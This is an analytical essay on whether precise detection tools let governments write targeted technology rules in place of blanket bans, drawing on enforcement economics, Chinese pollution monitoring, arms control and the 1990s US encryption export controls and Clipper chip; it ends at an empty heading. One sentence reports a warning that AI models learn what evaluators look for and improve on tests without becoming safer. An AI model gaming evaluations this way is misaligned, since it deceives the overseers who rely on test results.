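# How the Precision of Detection Tools Shapes Whether Technology Rules Are Targeted or Blanket

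## The claim and the theory behind it

A government can try to stop harmful uses of a technology with a targeted rule or a blanket one. A targeted rule, such as a ban on sending threats by email, restricts only the people, uses or systems that the government judges harmful. A blanket rule, such as a ban on email, restricts a whole technology, product or population, including harmless cases. Which kind a government can enforce depends partly on its detection tools, which are any means of telling whether a case falls under the rule, such as a scan, a laboratory test, an identity check, an audit of a company's records or a program that looks for a watermark.

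Many people who work on AI policy argue that governments resort to bans when they cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and that better measurement would let them write narrower rules. The economic theory behind this claim supports one half of it better than the other.

### Who argues for better measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. They wanted officials to test deployed systems for bias and robustness, follow progress on research benchmarks, and track where developers were using large amounts of computing power. Their model was work like a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems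 and found that many performed unevenly across demographic groups. They thought a steady supply of such information would let governments intervene earlier and less heavily, and that without it companies would keep surprising legislators, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

Whittlestone and Clark predicted bad laws in general, not bans in particular. An imprecise law can miss the harm it is meant to prevent just as easily as it can ban too much.

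In the essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit AI evaluation lab Transluce, makes the bolder argument that regulators cannot regulate what they cannot measure. The evidence comes from older industries. Infrared imaging made methane leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. Chassis dynamometers, machines that simulate the resistance of a road, gave American regulators repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency, which made fuel-economy standards possible. Genetic sequencing of bacteria let food inspectors trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product. For AI, Steinhardt wants standard test suites, cheaper evaluations and ways of auditing a model without exposing trade secrets. The essay also assumes that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI and mostly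 lack the instruments. If that assumption is wrong, better instruments could go unused.

Clark endorsed the essay in the newsletter Import AI. Anthropic had made a similar argument in *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, which called for more NIST funding and described the ability to evaluate AI systems as a precursor to smart regulation. The claim's best-known advocates overlap, and several of them build evaluations for a living. They may still be right, but these ties are a reason to want evidence from outside the field.

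### Encryption, and rules that fit badly

Encryption is a hard test for the claim because a well-encrypted message gives an outsider almost nothing to measure. An encryption program combines a message with a key, a long secret number, to produce what looks like random noise, whether the message is about a drug deal or a bank transfer. Anyone with the right key can recover the message. If the method is sound, anyone else has to try keys one after another, and each extra binary digit in the key doubles the number to try. In an ordinary email service, the company holds a key and can read its customers' mail. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the messages, so the company cannot read what it carries. This limits lawful access, the legal power of authorities to obtain communications or stored data, usually with a warrant. A company that holds the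 key can answer a warrant with readable messages, but one that runs an end-to-end encrypted service can hand over only encrypted messages and whatever it knows about who wrote to whom.

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. Many rules are both. A minimum driving age of 17, for example, keeps some careful 16-year-olds off the road and lets many reckless 30-year-olds drive. Legislators accept this because an officer can check a birth date in seconds but has no quick test for recklessness. Age here is a proxy, an easily checked quantity that stands in for what legislators care about.

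AI rules use proxies too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. These compromises can become less useful over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives an early trigger for AI rules, the computing power used in a language model's initial training, as its example of a proxy that went wrong.

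### When a ban is the best rule available

The theory comes from the economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), who asked in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* why governments so often forbid or cap an activity when standard economics recommends taxing it. One of their examples is Sunday liquor sales. A Sunday tax would discourage most buyers and still let the keenest ones pay extra. But shopkeepers could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to search the books to catch them. If the government bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and any passer-by who sees it open can complain to the police.

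Glaeser and Shleifer turn this into a small model. Every firm in an industry does the same damage, *t*, to the rest of society. Some firms gain *B* from operating, which is more than *t*, so they benefit society overall. The others gain only *b*, which is less than *t*, so society would be better off without them. An enforcer, who might be an official or an annoyed neighbour, earns a reward *A* for each conviction and does not care whether the convicted firm benefited society overall.

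To earn the reward, *A*, an enforcer may have to bear a finding cost, *K*, to discover a violation and a proof cost, *c*, to prove it in court. Under a ban, the activity itself is the violation, and Glaeser and Shleifer assume that anyone can see it for free. The enforcer therefore acts whenever *A* is larger than *c*. Under a tax, operating is legal and only non-payment is a violation, so the enforcer must first spend *K* to find out who has paid. The tax works only when *A* is larger than *K* + *c*. When *A* lies between *c* and *K* + *c*, a ban is the only rule that anyone will enforce. When *A* is below *c*, nobody enforces either rule.

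The tax corresponds to the targeted rule, because it drives out only the firms whose gains are smaller than the damage they cause.

Suppose 30% of firms gain 10 from the activity, the rest gain 2, and each firm that operates does 5 in damage. With no working rule, every firm operates, and welfare per firm is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 − 5, or −0.6. With a working ban, no firm operates and welfare is 0. With a working targeted rule, only the high-gain firms operate, and welfare per firm is 0.3 × (10 − 5), or 1.5. Suppose also that the enforcer's reward is 4 and the costs vary.

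| Finding cost *K* | Proof cost *c* | Where the reward of 4 falls | Best rule that works | Welfare per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | above *K* + *c* = 3 | targeted | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | between *c* = 1 and *K* + *c* = 6 | ban | 0 |
| any | 6 | below *c* = 6 | none | −0.6 |

The popular claim about AI amounts to saying that it lowers *K*. If *K* falls from 5 to 2, a government that could enforce only a ban can now enforce a targeted rule and gain 1.5 per firm.

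When the proof cost is 6, enforcers cannot afford to prove even that the activity took place, so a ban is as useless as a tax. Very weak detection therefore predicts no workable rule, rather than a ban. Bans fit the middle of the range, where an enforcer can show that someone is using the technology but not what for. A legislature can still pass a ban that nobody is able to enforce. This helps explain Steinhardt's examples. Governments had not banned natural gas before satellites could spot methane leaks. Measurement took methane and fuel economy from little or no enforceable rule to a fairly precise one, which is good news for people who build measuring tools but is little evidence of whether those tools replace bans.

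Even a working targeted rule is messier than the table suggests, because some firms still cheat. If every firm paid the tax, no enforcer would investigate, and if no enforcer investigated, no firm would pay. In equilibrium, therefore, some firms cheat and some enforcers investigate. Enforcers are indifferent between investigating and not investigating when the share of cheats, multiplied by *A* − *c*, equals *K*. When *K* is 2, two-thirds of the remaining firms cheat. (The working paper, *A Case for Quantity Regulation*, labels this fraction the share who pay, but an enforcer earns the reward only from a cheat, so it must be the share who don't.) The rule still works because the expected fine for cheating equals the tax of 5, so a firm that gains only 2 leaves rather than face either. Cutting *K* further to 0.5 would reduce the share of cheats to one in six.

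Glaeser and Shleifer argue against simply paying enforcers more, because bigger rewards encourage bad cases and false convictions. They also admit that crude rules lead to workarounds. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, for example, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

Two of the model's assumptions need checking when it is applied outside its original setting. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the unregulated industry does more harm than good. In the example above, that holds only while fewer than 37.5% of firms are the high-gain kind. If half of them were, leaving the industry alone would be worth 1 per firm, and a ban would lose that value. For a technology that most people use harmlessly, then, poor detection can be an argument for having no rule. The model also assumes that firms differ in how much they gain but all do equal damage, whereas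 users of encryption or AI differ mainly in the damage they do. For those technologies, *K* has to mean the cost of learning what somebody is using the tool for. The reasoning still applies, but the model is unlikely to provide real numbers.

And the government in the model is benevolent. It picks the best rule that it can enforce, which real legislatures may not do.

### Rare harms and false alarms

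The cost of finding harmful cases depends heavily on how rare they are. People often confuse two measures of a detection tool. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged cases that the rule actually targets. When harmful cases are rare, a tool can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

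Suppose a messaging service carries a billion messages, of which one in a million, or 1,000, are illegal. The service runs a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories such as harmful and benign. It catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces 900 correct flags and about a million wrong ones. Its precision is 0.09%, or fewer than one correct flag in 1,100, yet a vendor could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate. If a reviewer spent one minute on each flag, the finding cost would be more than 18 hours of work for each illegal message found.

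Catching all 1,000 illegal messages instead of 900 would barely raise precision. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. The alternative is to scan messages that are more likely to be illegal. If 1% of the messages were illegal, the same classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of 90%. A warrant that names a suspect is so useful partly because illegal messages are much less rare among people whom the police already have reason to suspect. A score on a test set is therefore not enough to determine whether a targeted rule is feasible, because feasibility also depends on how common the harm is in the population that the tool will actually scan.

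### When the officials are the problem

In February 2015 China's environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong province, after inspectors found major pollution violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. Officials cut power to an entire industrial park at midnight, and even firms that regulators had verified as compliant had to close. A senior local official later said that 60,000 jobs were lost and 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in loans defaulted as a result. Fine-particle pollution did fall by a quarter between January and May.

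In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, a 2023 book about such closures, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation". China could tell clean factories from dirty ones, at least among the big ones, because the government had installed automated monitors at all major industrial sources of pollution, with technology on a par with America's. So the simple version of the measurement claim, that China closed everything because it couldn't tell the factories apart, doesn't hold for the big ones.

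Van der Kamp argues that Beijing lacked control over its own local officials, who often shielded polluting firms. Leaders in the capital can easily check whether factories are shut, but not whether a distant regulator is policing hundreds of them properly. Her article *Blunt force regulation and bureaucratic control* (2020) supports this with data showing that places where officials complied less with orders from above got more of the blunt enforcement.

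In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, an interview with van der Kamp that shares the book's title, Goron (2023) raised the objection that poor cities may close factories because they cannot afford to regulate them one at a time. Van der Kamp partly agreed. A local official had told her that shutting firms is easier than monitoring them, and that it also hides which regulator failed, since nobody investigates when every firm gets the same punishment. But her data cover orders from higher levels of government. Those orders fell on the poorer regions that were least able to recover, and she doubts leaders would do that merely to save on inspections. She also found that closures and ordinary standards-based regulation were continuing side by side at similar intensity, so better monitoring had not replaced closures.

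This seems to correct the measurement claim more than refute it. There was still a measurement problem, but it was Beijing's difficulty in observing its officials. Glaeser and Shleifer made a similar point when they wrote that simple rules make it easier for an enforcer's superiors to check the enforcer's work.

If that is right, monitoring should help most when its results reach the people at the top, and there is good evidence that it does. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied China's introduction of real-time air monitors and found more and better-targeted enforcement, and less pollution. An earlier draft (Axbard and Deng, 2020) compared firms near the 552 monitors that the government introduced in 2015 with firms further away in the same cities. For firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor, the probability of enforcement rose by 60%, and the heaviest polluters got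 the stricter punishments. The effect seems to have depended on mayors whose promotion was at stake. It was also larger once outside firms, rather than local governments, controlled the monitors.

A detection tool may become less precise after a legislature adopts it, because the people being measured adapt to it. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments concentrated their efforts on the areas around the monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after outside firms took over the monitoring, local governments started buying significantly more from those firms. Critics expect something similar in AI. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, so a model can get better at the test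 without getting any safer.

### Telling one use from another

Arms control offers a different refinement, because negotiators have spent a century trying to limit weapons without limiting related civilian technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration matters because an inspector checking a widely used technology will also see many other things, including military and commercial secrets.

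Long-range rockets were a niche technology throughout the Cold War, but missiles became easier to distinguish from space launchers. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles and failed. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused them. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had become bigger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the first agreements to limit missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this shift came mostly from changes in the rockets rather than from better spy satellites. People who want targeted rules for a technology can therefore sometimes help make them possible by making the harmless version look different.

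By contrast, repeated talks on banning anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and satellites had so many uses that inspections would have revealed far too much. Vaynman and Volpe call it a "dead zone" for agreements when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely integrated. Nuclear technology's uses are just as hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But it is isolated from most other industry, so governments could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else.

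Detection tools therefore have a drawback that Glaeser and Shleifer leave out, which is that they can reveal other information along the way. Steinhardt proposes reducing this exposure with secure enclaves, sealed computing environments in which an auditor could test a model without being able to copy it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities. An article in War on the Rocks describes the biggest training clusters as a less certain case, somewhere between the easy and hard ones.

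The theory may not fully apply to domestic law. A treaty needs the consent of the countries it binds, so when detection is hopeless, the usual result is no treaty. A legislature, however, can impose a ban on people who never agreed to it. Vaynman and Volpe also left cryptography out of their sample because they considered it a support for weapons rather than a weapon itself.

### Other reasons for bans, and for dropping them

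Political bargaining sometimes explains a ban better than weak detection does, even when the ban follows weak detection. Economists have long observed that established firms like quantity limits because they keep out newcomers. Glaeser and Shleifer answer that this cannot explain Sunday liquor laws or hunting seasons, which affect everyone in the market equally. But technology rules often favour some firms over others, and police forces, security agencies and campaign groups all have preferences about the form of those rules. If bargaining explains a rule, the rule should change when the coalition behind it changes, even if the detection tools stay the same. It should also stay in place when a better tool arrives that no powerful group wants.

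Rights and moral principle can push in either direction. People who think an activity is simply wrong will want to eliminate it, however well inspectors can sort the cases. Others will reject a targeted rule because of how it is enforced. Scanning every private message means searching everyone, even though it may lead to punishment only for the guilty, so a lower false positive rate won't satisfy someone who objects to the search itself. Where principle decides the matter, judges and legislators should give reasons that would still hold if the tool were perfect.

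The last possibility is that the technology has spread too far for anyone to control. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that detecting a breach of a ban costs nothing, which is reasonable for an open liquor shop but much less so for software that anyone can copy and run at home. If detection is costly, a ban can fail the same way a tax does. This explanation is easy to confuse with the measurement claim because the blanket rule disappears in both cases. Under the measurement claim, however, the government has gained a finer tool, so a targeted rule should replace the ban. If the ban simply stopped working, the government may drop it without replacing it.

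## Export limits on encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, an American company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. The State Department kept encryption on its Munitions List and took advice on it from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. No law stopped Americans from using encryption at home. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of every product, so the export limits also weakened the encryption sold to Americans.

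Diffie and Landau (2005), who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, tell this history from the industry's side in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Whitfield Diffie also co-invented the public-key methods that protect internet commerce. They explain that goods with both military and civilian uses normally came under the Commerce Department, which had looser rules. Boeing, for example, could sell its 707 to foreign airlines even though Western air forces flew tankers based on the same aircraft, because officials looked at how a plane was fitted out and who was buying it. By contrast, an arms licence took weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a software company selling through resellers often could not identify.

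Officials could easily pick out some military encryption, such as the devices that identify aircraft to military radar. Office software was harder to classify, since it works the same way on a general's computer as on a banker's. By the 1990s, commercial encryption had both features of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, because civilians used it widely and nobody could tell the civilian kind from the military kind. So the government sorted products by strength. Diffie and Landau think this could never have worked, because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

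### Key length as the dividing line

The government judged the strength of encryption by the length of its key. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to give quick export approval to products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys no longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written in defence of strong encryption, reports that the government refused most applications to export longer keys, though it was more relaxed about products that protected financial information. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 briefing for Congress, covers the later stages.

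| Date | Keys that companies could export fairly freely | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | up to 40 bits | an approved algorithm |
| End of 1996 | up to 56 bits | a promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| September 1998 | up to 56 bits | a one-time government review |
| January 2000 | any length, for retail products and non-government buyers | a one-time review, and no sales to seven countries that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism |

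Key recovery was a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key for the authorities. From 1996, products that included key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. That year President Clinton also moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, but the State Department staff who had handled it moved too, and exporters still needed approval.

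Key length was easy to check because it was the same in every copy of a product, and a reviewer needed to know nothing about the buyer. But key length can be a misleading measure of strength, because a badly designed algorithm may have a shortcut that makes a long key worthless. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) warned in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that there is no sure way to find out whether such a shortcut exists. That may be why the 1992 deal named particular algorithms.

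If an encryption algorithm is sound, each extra bit in the key doubles the search, so the work grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536, from 40 bits to 56, and by 2^72, or nearly five billion trillion, from 56 to 128. The times below assume a machine that tests 88.8 billion keys a second and, on average, finds the right one halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
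| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 60 billion billion years |

A machine of that speed existed by July 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, built it on a budget of about $210,000 by connecting a personal computer to about 1,500 custom chips. EFF designed it to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method that the government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after searching 24.8% of the possible keys. EFF announced that week that the message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

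EFF wanted to contradict what officials had been telling Congress. At a House hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break a message. Crowell answered that a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. EFF estimated that doubling the money would double the speed, so $3 million worth of its machines would have needed less than three months. Crowell may have been right about the Cray, but general-purpose computers are poorly suited to breaking keys.

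This arithmetic is the same whoever uses the key. Suppose that one in a thousand foreign buyers of a 56-bit product was a criminal or a hostile government. A 40-bit limit would then block 999 harmless sales for every harmful one, a precision of 0.1%, and measuring key length more accurately would not improve it. The limit also failed to stop motivated users, who worried the security agencies most. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it.

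### What the limit protected

In *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a White House memorandum to senior officials, Clinton wrote that encryption used abroad could damage foreign policy and national security, and that international criminals could use it to threaten Americans. *Crypto Headache*, an article in the trade magazine eWeek, described the theory that terrorists and spies could hide behind encryption as easily as businesses could protect themselves with it. Officials restricted the product because they couldn't tell the two groups apart, which is very close to the measurement claim.

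EFF gave a different explanation in a 1997 bulletin that Kehl and colleagues quote, writing that the government had limited exports to whatever the NSA could crack. EFF was fighting the government in court at the time, and the NSA's abilities were secret, but the published costs make its explanation plausible. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an agency with $10 million worth of custom chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.005 seconds, for a tenth of a cent. A 56-bit key would take six minutes and cost $38. If a million messages each had their own key, reading them all would cost about $1,000 at 40 bits and $38 million at 56. EFF's machine turned out to be slower for the money, but the ratio between the two key lengths doesn't change. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the key-length limit kept the finding cost, *K*, low enough for an agency to read messages in bulk.

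The exceptions also suggest that officials cared more about access to keys than about who used the products. A drug dealer could hide among the users of a key-recovery product as easily as among those of any other product, but the government let companies export these products with keys of any length because the authorities could get the keys. Banks got favourable treatment too. In May 1997 the Commerce Department said it would approve products of any key length designed specifically for financial transactions. So officials could write a narrower rule when the buyers were easy to identify, but had difficulty doing so for the mass market.

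Diffie and Landau add that even 40-bit encryption got in the NSA's way. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which is too little time to break a key. While few people used encryption, the agency could treat every encrypted message as suspicious and record it. If many people used even weak encryption, the recordings would fill the agency's disks. The NSA therefore had a reason to keep encryption rare as well as weak, so the 40-bit limit was a compromise that probably satisfied no one.

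They also point out that most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly, rather than criminals. Officials began to talk more about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles as the Justice Department became involved in export policy. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, gave that department a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports.

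The export limits seem to have depended more on what the agencies could read than on who was dangerous, though reading messages is one way to learn who is dangerous. The government couldn't identify harmful buyers at the point of sale, so it tried to keep its ability to identify them later. People who make the measurement claim usually treat a blanket rule as a substitute for detection, but this one was partly a way to preserve it.

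### Why the controls loosened

If better detection had made the looser rules possible, it should have arrived before they did. The government freed 56-bit exports two months after EFF's machine succeeded, but this timing is weak evidence because Blaze and colleagues had published the approximate cost of such a machine in January 1996. The rules of January 2000 then let companies export 128-bit encryption, whose keys no machine could search. The government was giving up its ability to read messages and had nothing comparable to replace it. It planned a technical centre at the FBI to help police cope with encryption, but this was a response to the problem rather than an existing solution.

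Foreign competition had been weakening the controls for years. Foley (2019) notes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that foreign companies could build their own versions of DES because the United States had published the algorithm. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products roughly as good as American ones, according to a George Washington University study cited by Kehl and colleagues. Foreign competition alone didn't persuade the administration to relax the controls. In the 1996 order, Clinton had said that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and had exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability.

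American companies made the competition a political issue. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range was very wide, but it gave Congress an estimate to cite. A bill to relax the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, attracted 258 co-sponsors in the House, a clear majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto. Five committees approved versions of the bill, though two of those versions would have allowed strict controls to continue. The bill was on its way to the House floor in September 1999 when Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau describe the announcement as a capitulation that let the administration avoid a change in the law. The administration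 gave companies most of what they wanted and kept control of the regulations.

The courts also threatened the export limits. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as source code, the form in which people write and read programs. The government treated posting such code on the internet as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that the regulations worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme", which the First Amendment allows only with strong safeguards. The regulations gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and offered no appeal to a court. The dissenting judge thought most people use source code to protect their communications, not to express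 ideas.

The majority's reasons had nothing to do with how well officials could identify criminals, so they would have held even if the government had a perfect detection tool. But the ruling never became a lasting precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, then sent the case back to the original judges after the government changed the rules. Other courts had disagreed about whether source code was protected speech, and Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid the Supreme Court.

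Meanwhile, software had become very easy to copy. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the same source code. The department allowed the book but restricted the disk. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, whose free email program PGP used keys far longer than the limit and had spread abroad. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code in a typeface designed for scanners, and the government did not challenge it. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and Diffie and Landau suspect that the book was the reason. Open-source software, which anyone can download and modify, was harder still to regulate because there was often no single manufacturer to license, and foreign programmers could add encryption to American programs exported without it.

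These pressures seem to have affected different parts of the policy. The bill in Congress best explains why the White House acted in September 1999, while the lawsuit and the ease of copying best explain why the new rules included special provisions for source code. Foreign competition prompted the companies' complaints, and it became decisive in June 2000, when the European Union announced that it would end its own controls on exports among its members and close partners. *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a report by the law firm WilmerHale, says an American export official had just said that the United States would loosen its rules as far as necessary to keep its companies competitive. The United States matched the European change in July.

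The government still kept some limits, but the rules of January 2000 were more targeted than the old ones. They separated government customers from commercial ones, and ordinary retail products from equipment meant to protect large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. These distinctions raised new problems, such as how to treat a telephone company that a foreign government partly owned. But officials did not need a new detection tool to make them, because in 1992 they could already have asked who was buying a product and what kind of product it was.

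Detection may still have helped by making the loss of access to messages matter less. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him. Diffie and Landau suggest that agencies fighting terrorism were learning more from tracking who contacted whom than from reading messages. Their examples date from after the attacks, though, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1999.

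Bernstein objected that the government had loosened its controls without ending them. In *Details of the regulations*, he calls the provision for source code a "dramatic new exception", which means that the rule itself remained. According to a press release about his case, which the mailing list Politech carried in October 2002, cryptographers still had to send their software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners, and also had to wait for approval if the source code was not public. Bernstein continued his lawsuit on these grounds and lost in 2003, when the judge ruled that he lacked standing. McCullagh (2003) reported that the judge acted only after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules.

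He was right about the law, though the remaining burden was fairly light. About twenty years after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, EFF still advised programmers to notify the Commerce Department and the NSA when they published encryption source code. It considered the requirement an empty formality and said open-source publishers had gone nearly twenty years without harassment under the rules.

### Weaknesses that outlived the rules

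The weak encryption also outlasted the policy that produced it. To comply with the limits, companies had built an "export-grade" mode into software that secures connections between browsers and websites. Most engineers stopped using it once they no longer had to, but some devices and servers still supported it, largely unnoticed.

In March 2015 researchers revealed a weakness called FREAK, which let an attacker force a vulnerable browser to use the old export-grade keys, break them within hours and steal passwords. Kehl and colleagues cite a report that it affected connections between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. The keys were 512 bits long, which is weak for a public-key system because such systems need keys at least ten times longer than the kind in the tables above. In May 2015 researchers found a similar weakness, Logjam, which also forced connections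 down to export-grade strength.

A fixed limit on key length becomes more dangerous as computers improve. In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same job takes about a minute by 2015. The government had wanted encryption that its own agencies could break and most other people couldn't, but a fixed limit could only achieve this for a few years. Vermeer also links such limits to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations around the world.

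## The Clipper chip and wiretap-ready phone networks

While the Clinton administration limited the encryption that companies could export, it also promoted a kind it wouldn't have to limit. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that would scramble calls to keep out ordinary eavesdroppers but still let police with a warrant listen. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

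Some officials thought the alternative to key escrow was a ban. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history based partly on interviews with people from both sides, quotes a classified FBI report from 1992. The FBI wanted encryption that would protect legitimate users but that police could decrypt in real time, and it argued for prohibiting any other kind. Escrow seemed to offer a way to avoid a fight over a ban. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, remembered Al Gore saying that every other option required unsatisfying compromises, whereas key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

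If the measurement claim is right, a tool like Clipper should have made restrictions on encryption unnecessary. Officials would no longer have had to tell good users from bad ones in advance, because a judge could do it later, one suspect at a time.

### How the chip worked

The scheme had five steps.

1. Every chip had an identity number and its own permanent secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. Each part was as long as the whole key, so one part alone was no help in guessing it.
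2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call. The chips used it to encrypt the speech with Skipjack, an algorithm that the NSA kept secret.
3. Along with the speech, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's identity number and a copy of the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police who tapped the line could read the identity number and take it, with their court order, to the two agencies.
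5. The agencies released their parts of the permanent key. Police put the parts together, used the result to recover the call's key, and decrypted the call.

Because of the split, a corrupt official in one agency could not listen to anyone. Jarvis and Martin also stress that the government did not intend escrow for finding suspects, since police needed probable cause and a warrant before they could get a key. That made escrow very precise compared with most detection tools. One weakness was that a chip's permanent key could unlock every call the chip ever made. A warrant might cover a month of calls, but only official procedures would have kept the police to that month.

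The encryption itself was strong. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who became the scheme's best-known defender, led an outside review of Skipjack. According to Kehl and colleagues, the reviewers estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did at the time. The estimate fits the key lengths. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, and if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, 24 halvings take 36 years.

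In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the Clipper chip's access field and still encrypt their calls, so officials could not decrypt them even with the escrowed keys.

### A tool that criminals could refuse

The government planned to buy enough Clipper phones to make the chip the market standard, but nobody else had to buy one, and people could still choose other encryption. At a 1994 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use the one code whose keys the government held. If Leahy was right, the chip would mostly have given police access to people they had no reason to tap.

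Supporters had a partial answer because other encryption was hard to use. Denning and Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF, agree that PGP was too difficult for most people. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA expected encryption from small companies to contain mistakes the agency could exploit, so it worried mainly about products from large ones. Investigators could therefore have used escrow to catch criminals who relied on whatever encryption came with their phones.

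The Clipper chip was a precise tool, but to catch suspects careful enough to avoid it, the government would have needed a blanket ban on other encryption. Several pro-escrow bills in Congress, none of which passed, moved in that direction. They treated the internet as a foreign destination, which would in effect have made it illegal to distribute encryption online, even to other Americans.

The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, examined this option in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress. Its main recommendation, quoted by Kehl and colleagues, was that Americans should stay legally free to make, sell and use any encryption within the United States. The council argued that people would have many ways around a ban on unescrowed encryption, and that such a ban would almost certainly raise free-speech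 problems. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually instead of abolishing them, and to respect the legitimate needs of law enforcement as far as good information security allowed. But it judged that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm.

### Why the scheme failed

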